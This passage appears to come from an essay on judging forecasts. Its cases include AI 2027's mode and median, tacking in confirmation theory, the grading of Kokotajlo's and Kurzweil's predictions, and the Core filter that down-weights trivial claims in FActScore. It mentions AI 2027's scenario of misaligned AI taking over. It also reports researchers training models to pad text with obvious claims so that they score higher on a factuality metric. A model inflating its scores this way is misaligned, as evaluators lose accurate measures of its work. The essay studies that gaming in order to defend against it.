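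Many researchers and journalists nevertheless called RCP8.5 "business as usual", which sounds like what will happen if nobody acts. In 2020 the climate scientists Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters objected that the label was misleading, because the scenario's heavy coal use had become increasingly implausible. Christopher Schwalm and two colleagues replied that year that actual cumulative emissions since 2005 were within 1% of RCP8.5, and that the scenario was still useful for assessing risks up to mid-century.

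The reply doesn't justify the label. The pathways had diverged much less by 2020 than they would by 2100, so a close match in the early years is weak evidence about coal in 2080. Schwalm and colleagues make a stronger case that the scenario is useful, since an engineer can test a sea wall against an extreme case without expecting it to happen. The mistake was to use the extreme case as the default, and readers who saw it labeled that way were given no probability to show that it was unlikely.

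### What kind of document is AI 2027?

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) gives "predictive accuracy" as its goal and presents its scenario as a best guess, so it doesn't use the planners' defence. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who led the project, told the journalist Jasmine Sun that people write most fiction to entertain or to prove a point, whereas he sees value in trying to predict what will happen.

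The team wrote the scenario one period at a time, starting with the period up to the middle of 2025, until they reached an ending. They then threw the draft away and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play the parts of governments and companies, and on comments from more than 100 readers. This process produced the first ending, in which the United States and China race and AI kills almost everyone. Afterwards they wrote a more hopeful branch in which the leading company slows down. Eli Lifland, one of the team, explains why in Filan's *50* (2026), an episode of the podcast AXRP. They wanted to see what success would require, and they worried that a single ending would make them look more certain than they were.

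The title caused confusion about how certain they were. In November 2025 the team added a note that 2027 had been their modal year for AGI when they published, and that their medians were somewhat later. A footnote to the original text had already made the same point. The mode is the single most likely year, while the median is the date by which the chance reaches 50%. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI these probabilities:

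| | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | Later or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of arriving in that year | 10% | 20% | 15% | 10% | 8% | 37% |
| Chance of having arrived by then | 10% | 30% | 45% | 55% | 63% | |

The mode is 2027 and the median is 2029. The forecaster can truthfully call 2027 the most likely year and still think there is an 80% chance that AGI arrives in some other year or never.

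The team's medians in April 2025 were 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. By January 2026 they had moved to the end of 2030 and the start of 2035, respectively. Several newspapers compared the old mode with newer estimates based on medians, which made the change look bigger than it was. This was an error, but the team had also put the mode in the title and the medians only in a footnote and the supplements.

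The story also no longer matched its authors' beliefs when they published it. Its dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing, but his median had since moved later. Lifland told Filan that moving the events to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a great deal of work, so they made few changes. A story like this is much harder to revise than a single number because each event depends on the one before.

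### Why the most likely path is improbable

If a story has five turning points, and the most likely outcome at each has a 60% chance given the earlier ones, the whole path has a probability of 0.6⁵, or about 8%. It may still be the most likely path, but events have a 92% chance of departing from it somewhere. If they do, that is almost no evidence against the story's author.

A writer who works one period at a time can also miss the most likely path. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a government will require licences for large AI models. If it does, companies could respond in several ways, the most likely of which has a 40% chance. If it doesn't, there is a 90% chance that they will carry on as before. A writer who chooses the most likely event each time ends up with licences and the most likely response to them, which has a probability of 0.60 × 0.40, or 24%. The path where there are no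 licences and companies carry on as before has a probability of 0.40 × 0.90, or 36%. Starting again from the beginning, as Kokotajlo and colleagues did, gives writers a chance to notice this.

Even the most likely path can mislead. Lifland gives the example of a 3% chance each month that something extreme will happen. In any month the best guess is that it won't, so a writer who always follows the best guess will leave such events out. If the months are independent and each has at most one extreme event, the probabilities over three years are as follows.

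| What happens in 36 months | Probability |
|---|---|
| No extreme event | 33% |
| One extreme event, in one particular month | 1% |
| One extreme event, in any month | 37% |
| At least one extreme event | 67% |

The uneventful path is more than thirty times as likely as any path with one event in a specific month, but the chance of at least one such event is two in three. A scenario that includes one may therefore give a better idea of the future than the most likely path, even though that particular event will probably not occur. Lifland says the team tried not to make the story too normal and probably should have included more extreme events, although this would have given critics more to attack.

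The team chose what they thought most likely for the main features, such as misalignment (AI systems having goals that their developers did not intend) and government involvement, and then filled in details they knew to be unlikely. For instance, they had to give the AI systems some goal, so they had the systems come to value, for their own sake, things that help with almost any goal. Lifland recalls giving this a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%.

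A single story can't show such differences in confidence. Inference Magazine's review of *AI 2027* points out that Lifland's 80% interval for how long one capability would take ran from two weeks to 18 months. The team published these intervals in supplements, but the story itself gives one date for each event and doesn't show which dates the team could have moved by a year or more.

### Testing the case for concreteness

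Kokotajlo and colleagues argue that a complete picture makes people notice questions and connections they would otherwise miss. Criticism of *AI 2027* provides good evidence for this. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, points out the scenario's hidden assumption that the leading AI gains enormous power while everyone else's ability to defend themselves stays roughly the same. He thinks this is incompatible with the scenario's medical progress, since cancer and ageing are cured by 2029, a year before biological weapons kill almost everyone. He could hardly have raised this objection if *AI 2027* had claimed only that AI might cause extinction.

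The reviewer for Inference Magazine similarly used the story's figures for chips and AI workers to calculate that each automated programmer would have only about 25 high-end chips for experiments. The reviewer argued that the company would do better with fewer programmers and more experiments. The team also learned from the exercise when they tried to write a good ending in which solving alignment took longer than a few months and could not find political assumptions that made it realistic.

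Concreteness is also supposed to let people check later who was right. They can do this with a dated claim that the authors expected to come true, and the team has since graded its claims for 2025. But if the authors thought a detail was only 15% likely, its failure to happen doesn't show that they were wrong. A list of successes is also weak evidence of accuracy. Kokotajlo and colleagues say that an earlier scenario, which Kokotajlo wrote in 2021, got many things wrong but correctly predicted export controls on AI chips and training runs costing $100 million, among other things. Predicting the export controls was impressive, but a reader can't judge his overall accuracy without knowing how many other claims he made and how likely they seemed in 2021.

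The remaining argument is that scenarios help people prepare, as war games about Taiwan help the American military. Preparation sometimes requires very little forecasting. Morgan recommends starting from the decision and asking whether a different prediction would change it. Suppose a $10 million security upgrade would prevent a theft costing $200 million. It is worth buying if the chance of the theft is above 5%. People whose estimates range from 10% to 40% can agree to buy it without settling their differences. If their estimates range from 1% to 20%, they need a better forecast or a cheaper first step. Someone who refuses to give any probability can't tell which situation they are in.

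Preparation also suffers if people study only one story. Buterin warns against acting as though specific details of *AI 2027* were nearly certain. The AI Futures Project's own tabletop exercises help somewhat, because they start from the story's position in April 2027 and then let the players decide what happens. The project's *About Us* page explains that they start there because it is the last point in the story that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction". Most of the exercises end in superintelligence, but the AI is misaligned in only some of them, and a few escalate to a world war.

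### Forecast, assumption or illustration

A reader can sort the sentences in a scenario by how its authors treat them and by what would happen to the story without them. A sentence is a forecast if the authors give it a probability, or say that they expect it. It is an assumption if later events need it but the authors don't argue for it. It is an illustration if they could replace it with something else and leave the rest of the story much the same. These are examples from *AI 2027*:

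| Content of the story | Status | How to judge it |
|---|---|---|
| China steals the leading company's AI model in early 2027 | Forecast; it comes before the point where the team's confidence falls | Score it against its baseline probability |
| AI systems value for their own sake what helps with almost any goal | Forecast, at perhaps 10–20% | Score the probability, not the sentence |
| Other people's defences barely improve as the leading AI advances | Assumption | Ask whether the ending survives without it |
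| After a slowdown, the American AI is safe | Conditional forecast | Leave it unscored if there is no slowdown |
| The company is called OpenBrain; the AI triggers its biological weapons with a chemical spray | Illustration | Do not score it |

Some sentences belong in two categories. The theft is a forecast, but it also narrows the American lead, so the later race partly depends on it. If no theft occurs, a grader should mark the forecast wrong and also ask how much of the race would still happen.

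Readers should do this sorting before they know the results, using only what the authors had published by then. Otherwise an author can call whatever happened to come true a forecast and the rest illustration. The team's distinction between mode and median is acceptable because the footnote was published before anyone could know whether AGI would arrive in 2027. If the team had first mentioned its later medians in 2028, a grader would have good reason to ignore them.

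## When one part comes true, how much more should we believe the rest?

*AI 2027* predicts that China will steal the leading company's AI model early in 2027 and that superintelligence will arrive soon afterwards. If the theft happens, the whole story becomes more probable, because that part can no longer turn out false. But superintelligence doesn't necessarily become more probable. Philosophers of science call this the problem of irrelevant conjunction, or tacking, because someone can tack an unrelated claim onto a well-supported one and say that the evidence favours both.

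### The free ride

On an older account of evidence, an observation confirms a theory if the theory logically implies the observation. Hawthorne and Fitelson (2004), in *Re-solving Irrelevant Conjunction with Probabilistic Independence*, point out that the observation then also confirms the theory combined with any compatible claim. For example, if a theory of the tides implies a high tide tonight, so does that theory combined with the claim that someone lives on the Moon, and the high tide would confirm both.

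Defining confirmation as a rise in probability doesn't remove the problem. Hawthorne and Fitelson call X irrelevant to a hypothesis H if adding X makes the evidence E no more or less likely, so that P(E|H and X) = P(E|H). Bayes' theorem then gives

P(H and X|E) / P(H and X) = P(E|H and X) / P(E) = P(E|H) / P(E) = P(H|E) / P(H).

The probability of the conjunction therefore rises by the same factor as the probability of H alone. In the nine-part forecast, that factor was 1.5 for the eight obvious claims together and for all nine, even though the ninth claim itself became no more likely.

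It is a mistake to conclude that evidence for "H and X" must also be evidence for X because "H and X" implies X. The blog post *Bayesian Confirmation Philosophy and the Tacking Paradox (iv)* (2013) shows that, by this reasoning, evidence that confirms any hypothesis would also confirm every irrelevant claim compatible with it. Fitelson avoids this by denying that evidence for a conjunction has to be evidence for each part. The post criticizes his answer, but forecasts need the same distinction, because evidence can support a forecast as a whole without supporting every claim in it.

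### Padding good news and bad news

Hawthorne and Fitelson reply to the problem by showing that a claim with an irrelevant part added usually gains less support from the evidence than the original claim does, though this depends on how one measures support. Crupi and Tentori (2010), in *Irrelevant Conjunction*, added the case where the evidence counts against the claim.

Suppose claim A has a probability of 50% and an unrelated claim X has a probability of 10%, so the probability that both are true is 5%. If news raises the probability of A to 80%, the probability of both rises to 8%, and if news lowers A to 20%, the probability of both falls to 2%. The likelihood ratio in the table is the probability of the news if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

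| Measure of support | Good news: A | Good news: A and X | Bad news: A | Bad news: A and X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New probability divided by old | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| New probability minus old | +0.30 | +0.03 | −0.30 | −0.03 |
| Likelihood ratio | 4 | 1.7 | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| Crupi and Tentori's measure, Z | +0.60 | +0.03 | −0.60 | −0.60 |

The first measure gives the padded claim full credit for favorable evidence. The next two give it less credit, but they also give it less blame when the evidence is unfavorable. Crupi and Tentori illustrate this with an imaginary Dr. Cheap, who learns that the evidence has gone against his hypothesis, adds an unrelated one, and announces that the evidence damages the combination less. A forecaster whose prediction is failing could do the same. Crupi and Tentori examine eight established measures, and each one either gives a padded claim full credit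 for favorable evidence or lets padding reduce the blame for unfavorable evidence.

Their own measure, Z, allows neither. When evidence raises a claim's probability, Z is the rise as a share of the distance from the starting probability to 1. When evidence lowers it, Z is the fall as a share of the distance to 0. Fitelson suggested to them that one could instead accept that padding dilutes the effect of both kinds of evidence. They object that if evidence proves A false, it proves "A and X" false just as conclusively, so the padding shouldn't soften the result.

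Maher's *Bayesianism and Irrelevant Conjunction* (2004) objects that solutions based on reduced credit depend on the choice of measure and only soften the conflict with intuition. For someone reading a forecast, a more serious problem is that a single reduced number doesn't show which part is weak. A low score could mean weak evidence for the whole forecast, or strong evidence for half of it and none for the rest.

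The philosopher Gerhard Schurz deals with this by checking the parts of a claim separately. "I feel good" raises the probability of "I feel good and you feel bad", but only because the evidence is one half of the claim. Schurz calls this pseudo-confirmation. Evidence genuinely confirms a claim only if it supports the parts that go beyond the evidence. The confirmation is full if all those parts become more probable, and partial if some do and none becomes less probable. To apply this to a forecast, a reader lists the parts that are still open and checks whether each has become more probable on its own. By that test, the nine-part forecast received only pseudo-confirmation.

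### The most that one success can add

Sometimes an open component does gain, and then there is a limit on how much. By the conjunction rule, P(A and B) is at most P(B). Dividing both sides by P(A) gives

P(B|A) = P(A and B) / P(A) ≤ P(B) / P(A),

and dividing by P(B) gives

P(B|A) / P(B) ≤ 1 / P(A).

So the success of A can multiply the probability of B by at most 1/P(A), whatever A and B are about.

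| What came true | Its probability beforehand | Largest possible factor | Highest a 10% claim could go |
|---|---|---|---|
| One obvious component | 0.95 | 1.05 | 10.5% |
| Eight independent obvious components | 0.66 | 1.5 | 15% |
| Eight obvious components that succeed or fail together | 0.95 | 1.05 | 10.5% |
| One speculative component | 0.20 | 5 | 50% |

Taking logarithms shows that a component can add no more bits of support to another claim than its own surprisal. The obvious component can add at most 0.07 bits, and the speculative one at most 2.3.

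The limit depends on the probability the reader gave A beforehand, so two readers with different expectations can reasonably learn different amounts from the same success. It also applies to everything the reader learned, not just the fact that A came true. "AI models will improve next year" may be 95% likely, but if they improve three times as fast as anyone expected, that speed can justify a large change of mind. A forecaster who predicted only that models would improve hasn't earned credit for the speed.

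When part of a prediction is very likely to come true, its failure can change the probability of the other parts much more than its success can. A claim with a 95% probability has a 5% chance of failing, so its failure can make another claim up to 20 times as likely. Its failure also reduces to zero the probability of any claim that depends on it being true.

### Good reasons to carry belief over

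One good reason is that the later event depends on the earlier one. In the licensing example, once the law passes, the probability that the courts will uphold it rises from 24% to 80%. This is the largest increase the limit allows, because the courts can uphold the law only if it passes.

Two events can also share a cause, such as the pace of AI progress. Suppose there is a 30% chance that progress is fast. If it is, a model has an 80% chance of passing a difficult test this year, and AI has a 40% chance of doing most commercial programming next year. If progress is slow, the chances are 20% and 5%. When a model passes the test, the probability of fast progress rises from 30% to 63%, and the probability of automated programming rises from 15.5% to 27%. The second probability rises because passing the test is evidence of fast progress, even though it doesn't cause the automation.

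Finally, a success can show that the forecaster is reliable. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a forecaster has unusual insight. Speculative claims come true half the time for forecasters with insight and 10% of the time for others, so each of this forecaster's speculative claims has an 18% chance of coming true. If one does, the chance of insight rises to 56%, and the chance that the next speculative claim comes true rises to 32%. If the reader instead sees eight obvious claims come true, and forecasters with insight get such claims right 97% of the time and others 95%, the chance of insight rises only to 23%, and the chance that a speculative claim comes true rises from 18% to 19%.

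| Reason for the increase | What came true, and its probability | Belief in the other claim | Factor | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence | The law passes (30%) | 24% → 80% | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Shared cause | A model passes the test (38%) | 15.5% → 27% | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| Reliability | One speculative claim (18%) | 18% → 32% | 1.8 | 5.6 |
| Reliability | Eight obvious claims (69%) | 18% → 19% | 1.06 | 1.5 |

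The limit applies to all three reasons, since we can derive it without assuming anything about why A and B are connected. Reliability is the only reason that can support a claim about a different subject, so it is the easiest to overuse. For example, a forecaster who is good at predicting chip prices may have no insight into wars.

### The record of "What 2026 Looks Like"

The summary of *AI 2027* that Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum lists "previous forecasting successes" among what informed the scenario. The best known is Daniel Kokotajlo's essay *What 2026 looks like* (2021), published more than a year before ChatGPT was released. He wrote it one year at a time, much as he later wrote *AI 2027*, and said he fully expected the real world to diverge from it quickly.

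In February 2025 an independent grader picked out 35 predictions for the first three years and published the results as *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far*.

| Year | Right | Partly right or ambiguous | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

(The post's total row gives 8 and 6 in the last two columns, which is an addition error.) The share that were fully right fell from 78% in the first year to 44% in the third.

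The grader also rated each prediction's difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (prescient). Correctness, scored from 0 to 2, averaged 1.43, and correctness multiplied by difficulty averaged 3.37. Dividing the second average by the first gives an average difficulty, weighted by correctness, of about 2.4, where 2 means expert consensus and 3 means speculative but in line with trends. Every clear miss had a difficulty of 3 or more. Much of the 54% hit rate therefore came from claims that informed people would have accepted in 2021. These ratings are rough, because the grader spent about an hour on the exercise, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several scores after hearing from Eli Lifland, Kokotajlo's co-author.

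Some of the hits were still surprising. The grader was most impressed by the predictions that AI companies' revenue would cover training costs within about a year, that 2024 would bring no substantially bigger models, and that the largest training run would use about 5 × 10²⁵ operations. In her interview with Kokotajlo, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026), the journalist Clara Collier also picks out his prediction that by 2025 developers would care less about making models bigger than about letting them run longer before answering. But she counts the claim about bigger models in 2024 as a miss, and Kokotajlo agreed.

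| Prediction | Outcome | How surprising it was in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| People pay for chatbots (2022) | Right | Hardly; the Chinese market was already worth $420 million a year |
| Revenue covers training costs within about a year (2023) | Right | Very |
| No substantially bigger models (2024) | Graders disagree | Very |
| New factories ease the chip shortage (2024) | Wrong; the shortage got worse | Speculative |
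| Models run longer before answering (2025) | Right | Very, at least outside the AI companies |
| AI propaganda and censorship divide the internet (by 2026) | Mostly wrong | Not very; many people feared it |

### How far the record carries

Scott Alexander, another author of *AI 2027*, gives the generous reading in *Introducing AI 2027* (2025). He writes that Kokotajlo "got it all right," then lists exceptions. The United States restricted chip exports to China in 2022, earlier than in the essay. AI also matched people at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2022, though Kokotajlo had expected this in 2025, and the wave of propaganda he predicted never came. Alexander argues that these errors look small given how little AI could do in 2021, when a model could barely add single-digit numbers.

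The order of events supports this reading better than the number of correct predictions does. Kokotajlo expected programs that predict text to become chatbots, then to write notes to themselves as they worked through a problem, and then to act as agents. All of this happened roughly when he said it would, though he told Collier that he was lucky with the exact years. When he was wrong about AI's abilities, he was often too cautious. He predicted that hundreds of millions of people would regularly use chatbots in 2026, and he says the number is already in the billions.

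A sceptic can reply that these ideas were less surprising to people who worked in AI. On the forum LessWrong, Thane (2025) asked Kokotajlo whether his predictions were unusually good or were fairly basic ones about a subject that few people were watching. Kokotajlo replied that paying attention early is how people make good predictions, and recalled that acquaintances at OpenAI and Anthropic had thought the essay "about right" in 2021. If so, the baseline was much higher among insiders than among the public, and he may have less of an advantage now that far more people follow AI closely.

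Luck and selection may also have helped. Kokotajlo wrote the essay for a workshop he organised with Katja Grace, and *Vignettes Workshop (AI Impacts)* links to stories by other participants. AI Impacts' *AI Vignettes Project* (2021) aimed to collect many such histories. If twenty people each have a 5% chance of looking impressive by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one of them will. This effect probably explains only a little of his success, because readers had picked him out before most of his predictions came due. OpenAI hired him about a year after the essay appeared.

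The hardest objection to answer is that graders have seen only the easier part of the forecast. In a later comment on the essay, Kokotajlo said he had drafted a chapter for 2027 in which AI takes over, but never finished it. He wanted this on the record because readers who didn't expect a takeover for twenty years had found the published chapters reasonable. He thinks the events in those chapters would be strong evidence that a takeover was near. This is a claim about P(B|A), the probability of a takeover (B) given capable AI assistants (A). The arrival of the assistants confirms A but doesn't test his estimate of P(B|A).

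*AI 2027* continues from about the same point. Kokotajlo told Thane that its events were harder to predict than those in the 2021 essay, which mostly extended existing trends, because its AI systems begin to improve themselves very rapidly after two years of ordinary progress. It also relies on forecasts of how governments and companies will behave, and the 2025 grader thought Kokotajlo's predictions about society were less accurate than his technical ones.

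When Collier asked Kokotajlo how much his record should make her believe him now, he answered, "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either." To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a reader starts with a 20% chance that Kokotajlo has unusual insight into rapid self-improvement. The reader gives rapid self-improvement before 2030 a probability of 30% if he has that insight and 5% if he doesn't, which comes to 10% overall. A generous reader might think someone with that insight was ten times as likely to produce the 2021 record as someone without it, while a sceptical reader might think only twice as likely.

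| Reading of the 2021 record | Chance that he has the insight | Probability of rapid self-improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Before considering it | 20% | 10% |
| Sceptical | 33% | 13% |
| Generous | 71% | 23% |
| His insight covers only ordinary progress | 20% | 10% |

The generous reader more than doubles the probability but still thinks the claim is probably false. Readers disagree mostly about whether skill at predicting chatbots and agents extends to predicting what happens once AI does the research, and no number of correct predictions about 2022 to 2026 can settle that. Direct evidence about the pace of progress, such as the AI Futures Project's measurements, helps to assess the claim without assuming anything about Kokotajlo's skill.

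## How should a prediction be split, and which parts were obvious at the time?

The 2025 grader of Kokotajlo's essay had to decide which statements counted as separate predictions and how difficult each one had been. Both decisions can greatly change a forecaster's record, and the grader made them years after the essay appeared. Researchers who check AI-written text for errors face a similar problem and have measured how easily a writer can exploit it.

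### A high score for stating the obvious

Language models often mix true and false claims in the same sentence. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna et al., 2023) found this in 40% of the sentences in biographies written by ChatGPT. Some earlier researchers had labeled such sentences "partially supported", which graders apply inconsistently, and others had marked the whole sentence false. FActScore instead splits a text into "atomic facts", short statements that each contain one piece of information, and reports the share supported by a trusted source such as Wikipedia. ChatGPT's biographies scored 58%.

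This score is a hit rate that gives every fact the same weight. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Core* that a model could therefore get a perfect score for a biography of Joe Biden by writing "Biden is a human" ten times. They trained Mistral 7B and the weaker GPT-2 to write two kinds of bad biography. The first kind made claims that are true of almost anyone, such as that the person has a name and can breathe. The second kept rephrasing one easy fact. The first kind scored 83% for Mistral and 82% for GPT-2, while Mistral's ordinary biographies scored 54%.

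Obvious claims can also hide errors. In another experiment, the researchers replaced about half of the true claims in some biographies with false ones, then added obvious sentences. With enough of these sentences, the altered biographies scored higher than the originals.

### How Core removes the padding

Core is a filter that weights each claim by how informative it is, after a language model has split the text and before the claims are fact-checked. It uses a short list of statements that are true of almost anyone in the domain, such as "X is a person", "X breathes" and "X is famous". Another model estimates how probable the claim is given each statement on the list. The claim's weight is the negative logarithm of the highest of these probabilities, so "X has certain abilities" gets a weight near zero, while "X flew to the Moon" gets a large one.

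Core then looks for claims that entail other claims. One claim entails another if it can't be true while the other is false. For instance, the claim that Michael Collins piloted the command module on Apollo 11 entails that he was a pilot. Checking both would count some of the same information twice, so Core keeps at most one of them.

Core subtracts a small amount from every weight, which makes the weights of the most obvious claims negative. It then selects the set of compatible claims with the highest total weight, which leaves out those obvious claims. Finally, a fact-checker calculates what share of the set is true.

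Jiang and colleagues give the example of a claim that a coin lands both heads and tails. A model might split it into the whole claim and its two halves. If every claim had the same weight, the filter would keep the two halves because together they outweigh the whole claim, and the score would be 50%. Core instead weights claims by surprisal, which is one bit for each half and infinite for the whole claim, because the whole claim is impossible. It therefore keeps the whole claim, and the score is 0.

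| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral, obvious claims | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral, repeated claims | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, obvious claims | 82.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2, repeated claims | 35.4% | 5.4% |

Core also worked on other subjects and with other ways of splitting and checking. On medical questions, it cut the score of Mistral's obvious answers from 84% to 4% and that of its ordinary answers from 83% to 71%, so even ordinary answers get some of their score from easy or repeated claims. Jiang and colleagues warn that Core can't prevent every way of inflating a score, and that it depends on the models that judge probability and entailment.

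In the nine-part forecast, a filter like Core would drop the eight obvious claims and grade only the claim that a government will take control of an AI laboratory. A forecaster with no insight would then expect a score of 10% instead of 86%. In a biography, the claim that the subject breathed is obvious whenever it was written, but a claim about AI can be surprising in 2021 and obvious in 2023. The grader therefore needs to know what informed people expected on the day the forecaster published the claim.

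### Rules for splitting a forecast

The word that joins two claims usually shows how to split them.

| Wording | What to score | What to void |
|---|---|---|
| A and B; A, but B; A, though B | A and B separately | B, if it needed A and A did not happen |
| A or B | One component, true if either happens | Nothing |
| A because B | A, B, and the claim that B caused A | The causal claim, unless A and B both happened |
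| X will do A in order to achieve B | X does A, and X's aim is B | The aim, if X does not do A |
| If A, then B | B | B, if A does not happen |

When a prediction says "A and B", the baseline for B should depend on whether A happened. In the earlier example of a shared cause, a model had a 38% chance of passing a difficult test, and AI had a 15.5% chance of doing most commercial programming the following year. Scored separately, the two claims have a total surprisal of 4.1 bits. But one success makes the other more likely, so the chance of both is 10.3%, or only 3.3 bits. To avoid counting the overlap twice, the grader can give the programming claim a baseline of 27% if the model passes the test and 8% if it fails.

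Graders should not split an "or" claim. Suppose a forecaster writes that Anthropic, Google or OpenAI will have the top-ranked model at the end of the year, and gives them chances of 40%, 35% and 20%. Those chances add up to 95%, so the claim is obvious. If a grader splits it into three and OpenAI comes first, the forecaster seems to have made two mistakes and one impressive prediction instead of one safe prediction.

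If a forecaster predicts that Congress will pass a licensing law because of a cyberattack, "because" adds a third claim that is harder to check than the other two. News reports may show that the attack happened and the law passed, but deciding whether the attack caused the law requires an estimate of what Congress would have done without it. A forecaster who writes that a company will buy a power station in order to train larger models has predicted a purchase and a motive, but hasn't said that the company will succeed. By contrast, Armstrong and Sotala, who sorted AI predictions into types, treat a plan as a conditional prediction that anyone who carries it out will reach the goal.

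Voiding prevents one failure from counting several times. Min and colleagues did something similar by having graders remove statements that depended on an earlier false one. But if every component counts equally, voiding also lets forecasters inflate their hit rate. Suppose someone makes many forecasts, each with a first step that has a 50% chance and three further steps that are certain to follow from it. Each success adds four hits, while each failure adds only one miss because the other three steps are voided. The forecaster's hit rate therefore approaches 80%, even though the first step happens only half the time. Baselines solve this because a step that was certain to follow has no surprisal.

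Two thresholds for the same quantity need similar care. If a forecaster predicts that a model will score above 70% on a test and also above 80%, the second claim entails the first. Core would keep only the 80% claim, so a score of 75% would count as a complete failure. A grader can keep both claims by scoring the 70% threshold first and the 80% threshold only if the model passes 70%.

An example given in a prediction should not be split off as a component. The forecast "hackers will use AI to shut down a large organisation, such as a hospital chain" would be just as true if they shut down a large bank. But if the forecaster goes on to predict that patients will die, an attack on a hospital or something similar becomes a necessary step.

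A component also has to keep enough context for someone to check it. *DNDSCORE* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024) discusses the false statement that Quentin Tarantino was one of the most influential film directors of the 1930s. Splitting this without context gives two true claims, that he was a director and that he was highly influential, and one false claim, that he worked in the 1930s. Adding the context back to each claim makes all three false, because each now mentions the 1930s. In the paper's tests, the average score for the same set of biographies ranged from 33% to 62%, depending on the methods used to split the text, add context and check the claims. Its solution is to give the checker the short claim and its context separately, and tell it to judge only the claim. For a forecast, the claim might be "the courts uphold the law by 2029", and the context would identify the law.

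### A worked example

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), the inventor Ray Kurzweil described the world as he expected it to be in 2009. One passage, which The New Atlantis reprinted from a review in Forbes, says that advances in computing have kept the economy growing. It adds that price deflation "is now occurring outside the computer field" because the falling cost of computing deeply affects almost every sector. A grader could split it like this:

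| Component | Where to look for a baseline | What to settle before grading |
|---|---|---|
| The economy grows from 1999 to 2009 | Economic forecasts from 1999 | Which country |
| Advances in computing cause the growth | Economists' estimates from the 1990s | How much of the growth they must explain |
| Prices fall outside computing | Inflation forecasts from 1999 | Whether prices in general must fall, or only some |
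| Cheaper computing deeply affects almost every sector | Business surveys from 1999 | What counts as "deeply" |
| That effect causes the fall in prices | Probably none | What would have happened without it |

Kurzweil also mentions that prices were already falling within the computer industry. This was known in 1999, so it is context and earns no credit.

American consumer prices did fall slightly in 2009, which few economists would have expected ten years earlier. But they fell mainly because energy had become much cheaper during a deep recession, so the causal claim was wrong. A grader who looked only at the third component could still count the prediction as an impressive success.

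### Four grades for Kurzweil

Graders have disagreed widely about Kurzweil's predictions for 2009. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) counted 147 predictions and judged 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) divided the same predictions into 172 statements and asked volunteers to grade them. Nine volunteers made 531 assessments on a five-point scale from true to false, and a separate group on the website Youtopia made 204.

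| Grader | What they graded | Correct or mostly correct |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, in an earlier count | 108 predictions | 94% |
| Kurzweil, in 2010 | 147 predictions | 86% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 statements | 42% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 171 statements | 30% |

Much of the gap comes from how the graders interpreted words. Kurzweil had predicted that computers would commonly be "embedded in clothing and jewelry", and he counted phones in pockets and iPods pinned to blouses as fulfilling this. He also counted some predictions as essentially correct because he expected them to come true within a few years. Armstrong allowed two extra years, but told the volunteers not to give an ambiguous statement the benefit of the doubt. Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 did worse. Armstrong's *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* split them into 105 statements, and volunteers judged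 more than half to be strongly wrong.

Readers also disagreed about how the predictions were split. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, and added, "Local roads, though, are still predominantly conventional." One volunteer marked the first statement false and the second true, then questioned why the second should count. Another reader replied that "A, though B" asserts A and B independently, unlike "A, because B". Others objected that the remark about local roads only clarified the first statement, or that the two statements together made one ambitious prediction.

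The reader who defended the split was right that the two statements are logically separate, because local roads could have changed even if long-distance roads had not. But Kurzweil shouldn't gain much from predicting that local roads would stay conventional if almost everyone in 1999 expected the same. A grader could mark that prediction true but, because of its low surprisal, give it less credit than a correct prediction about intelligent roads.

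Armstrong told the volunteers to judge accuracy and apply "no penalty for triviality", so "computers will get faster" counted as a full success. This made the grading simpler, but the totals could not show how much insight Kurzweil had. *Futurist predictions*, a review of well-known futurists, shows how much the choice of claims matters. It puts Kurzweil's accuracy at 7% on a different list of predictions and the economist Bryan Caplan's at 100%, but notes that Caplan's predictions were mostly very conservative.

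### Why graders can't judge obviousness afterwards

Asking Armstrong's volunteers to mark the obvious statements would not have worked, as an exchange between two readers of his results shows. Kurzweil had predicted that China would become a powerful economic player. One reader called this obvious, because in 1999 China already had the world's seventh-largest economy and was growing faster than the six ahead of it. The other replied that fast-growing countries often stall, as Japan had, and that China's growth looked inevitable only in hindsight. The first reader challenged the second to make a forecast using only information from 1999. The second refused, because anyone choosing that information in 2013 would already know the outcome.

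Experiments by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff support the second reader. In 1975 he gave people a description of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. People who did not know the result gave a British victory an average probability of about 34%. Those he had told that the British won gave it 57%. In another experiment, he asked people to answer as if they did not know the result, and they still gave the reported outcome a higher probability. This effect is called hindsight bias.

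It also affects people's memories of their own forecasts. Before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to estimate the probability of possible events during the trips. When asked later to recall their estimates, the students tended to overstate the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened. A forecaster's recollection that an idea seemed "about right" to colleagues several years ago is therefore weak evidence of the idea's baseline.

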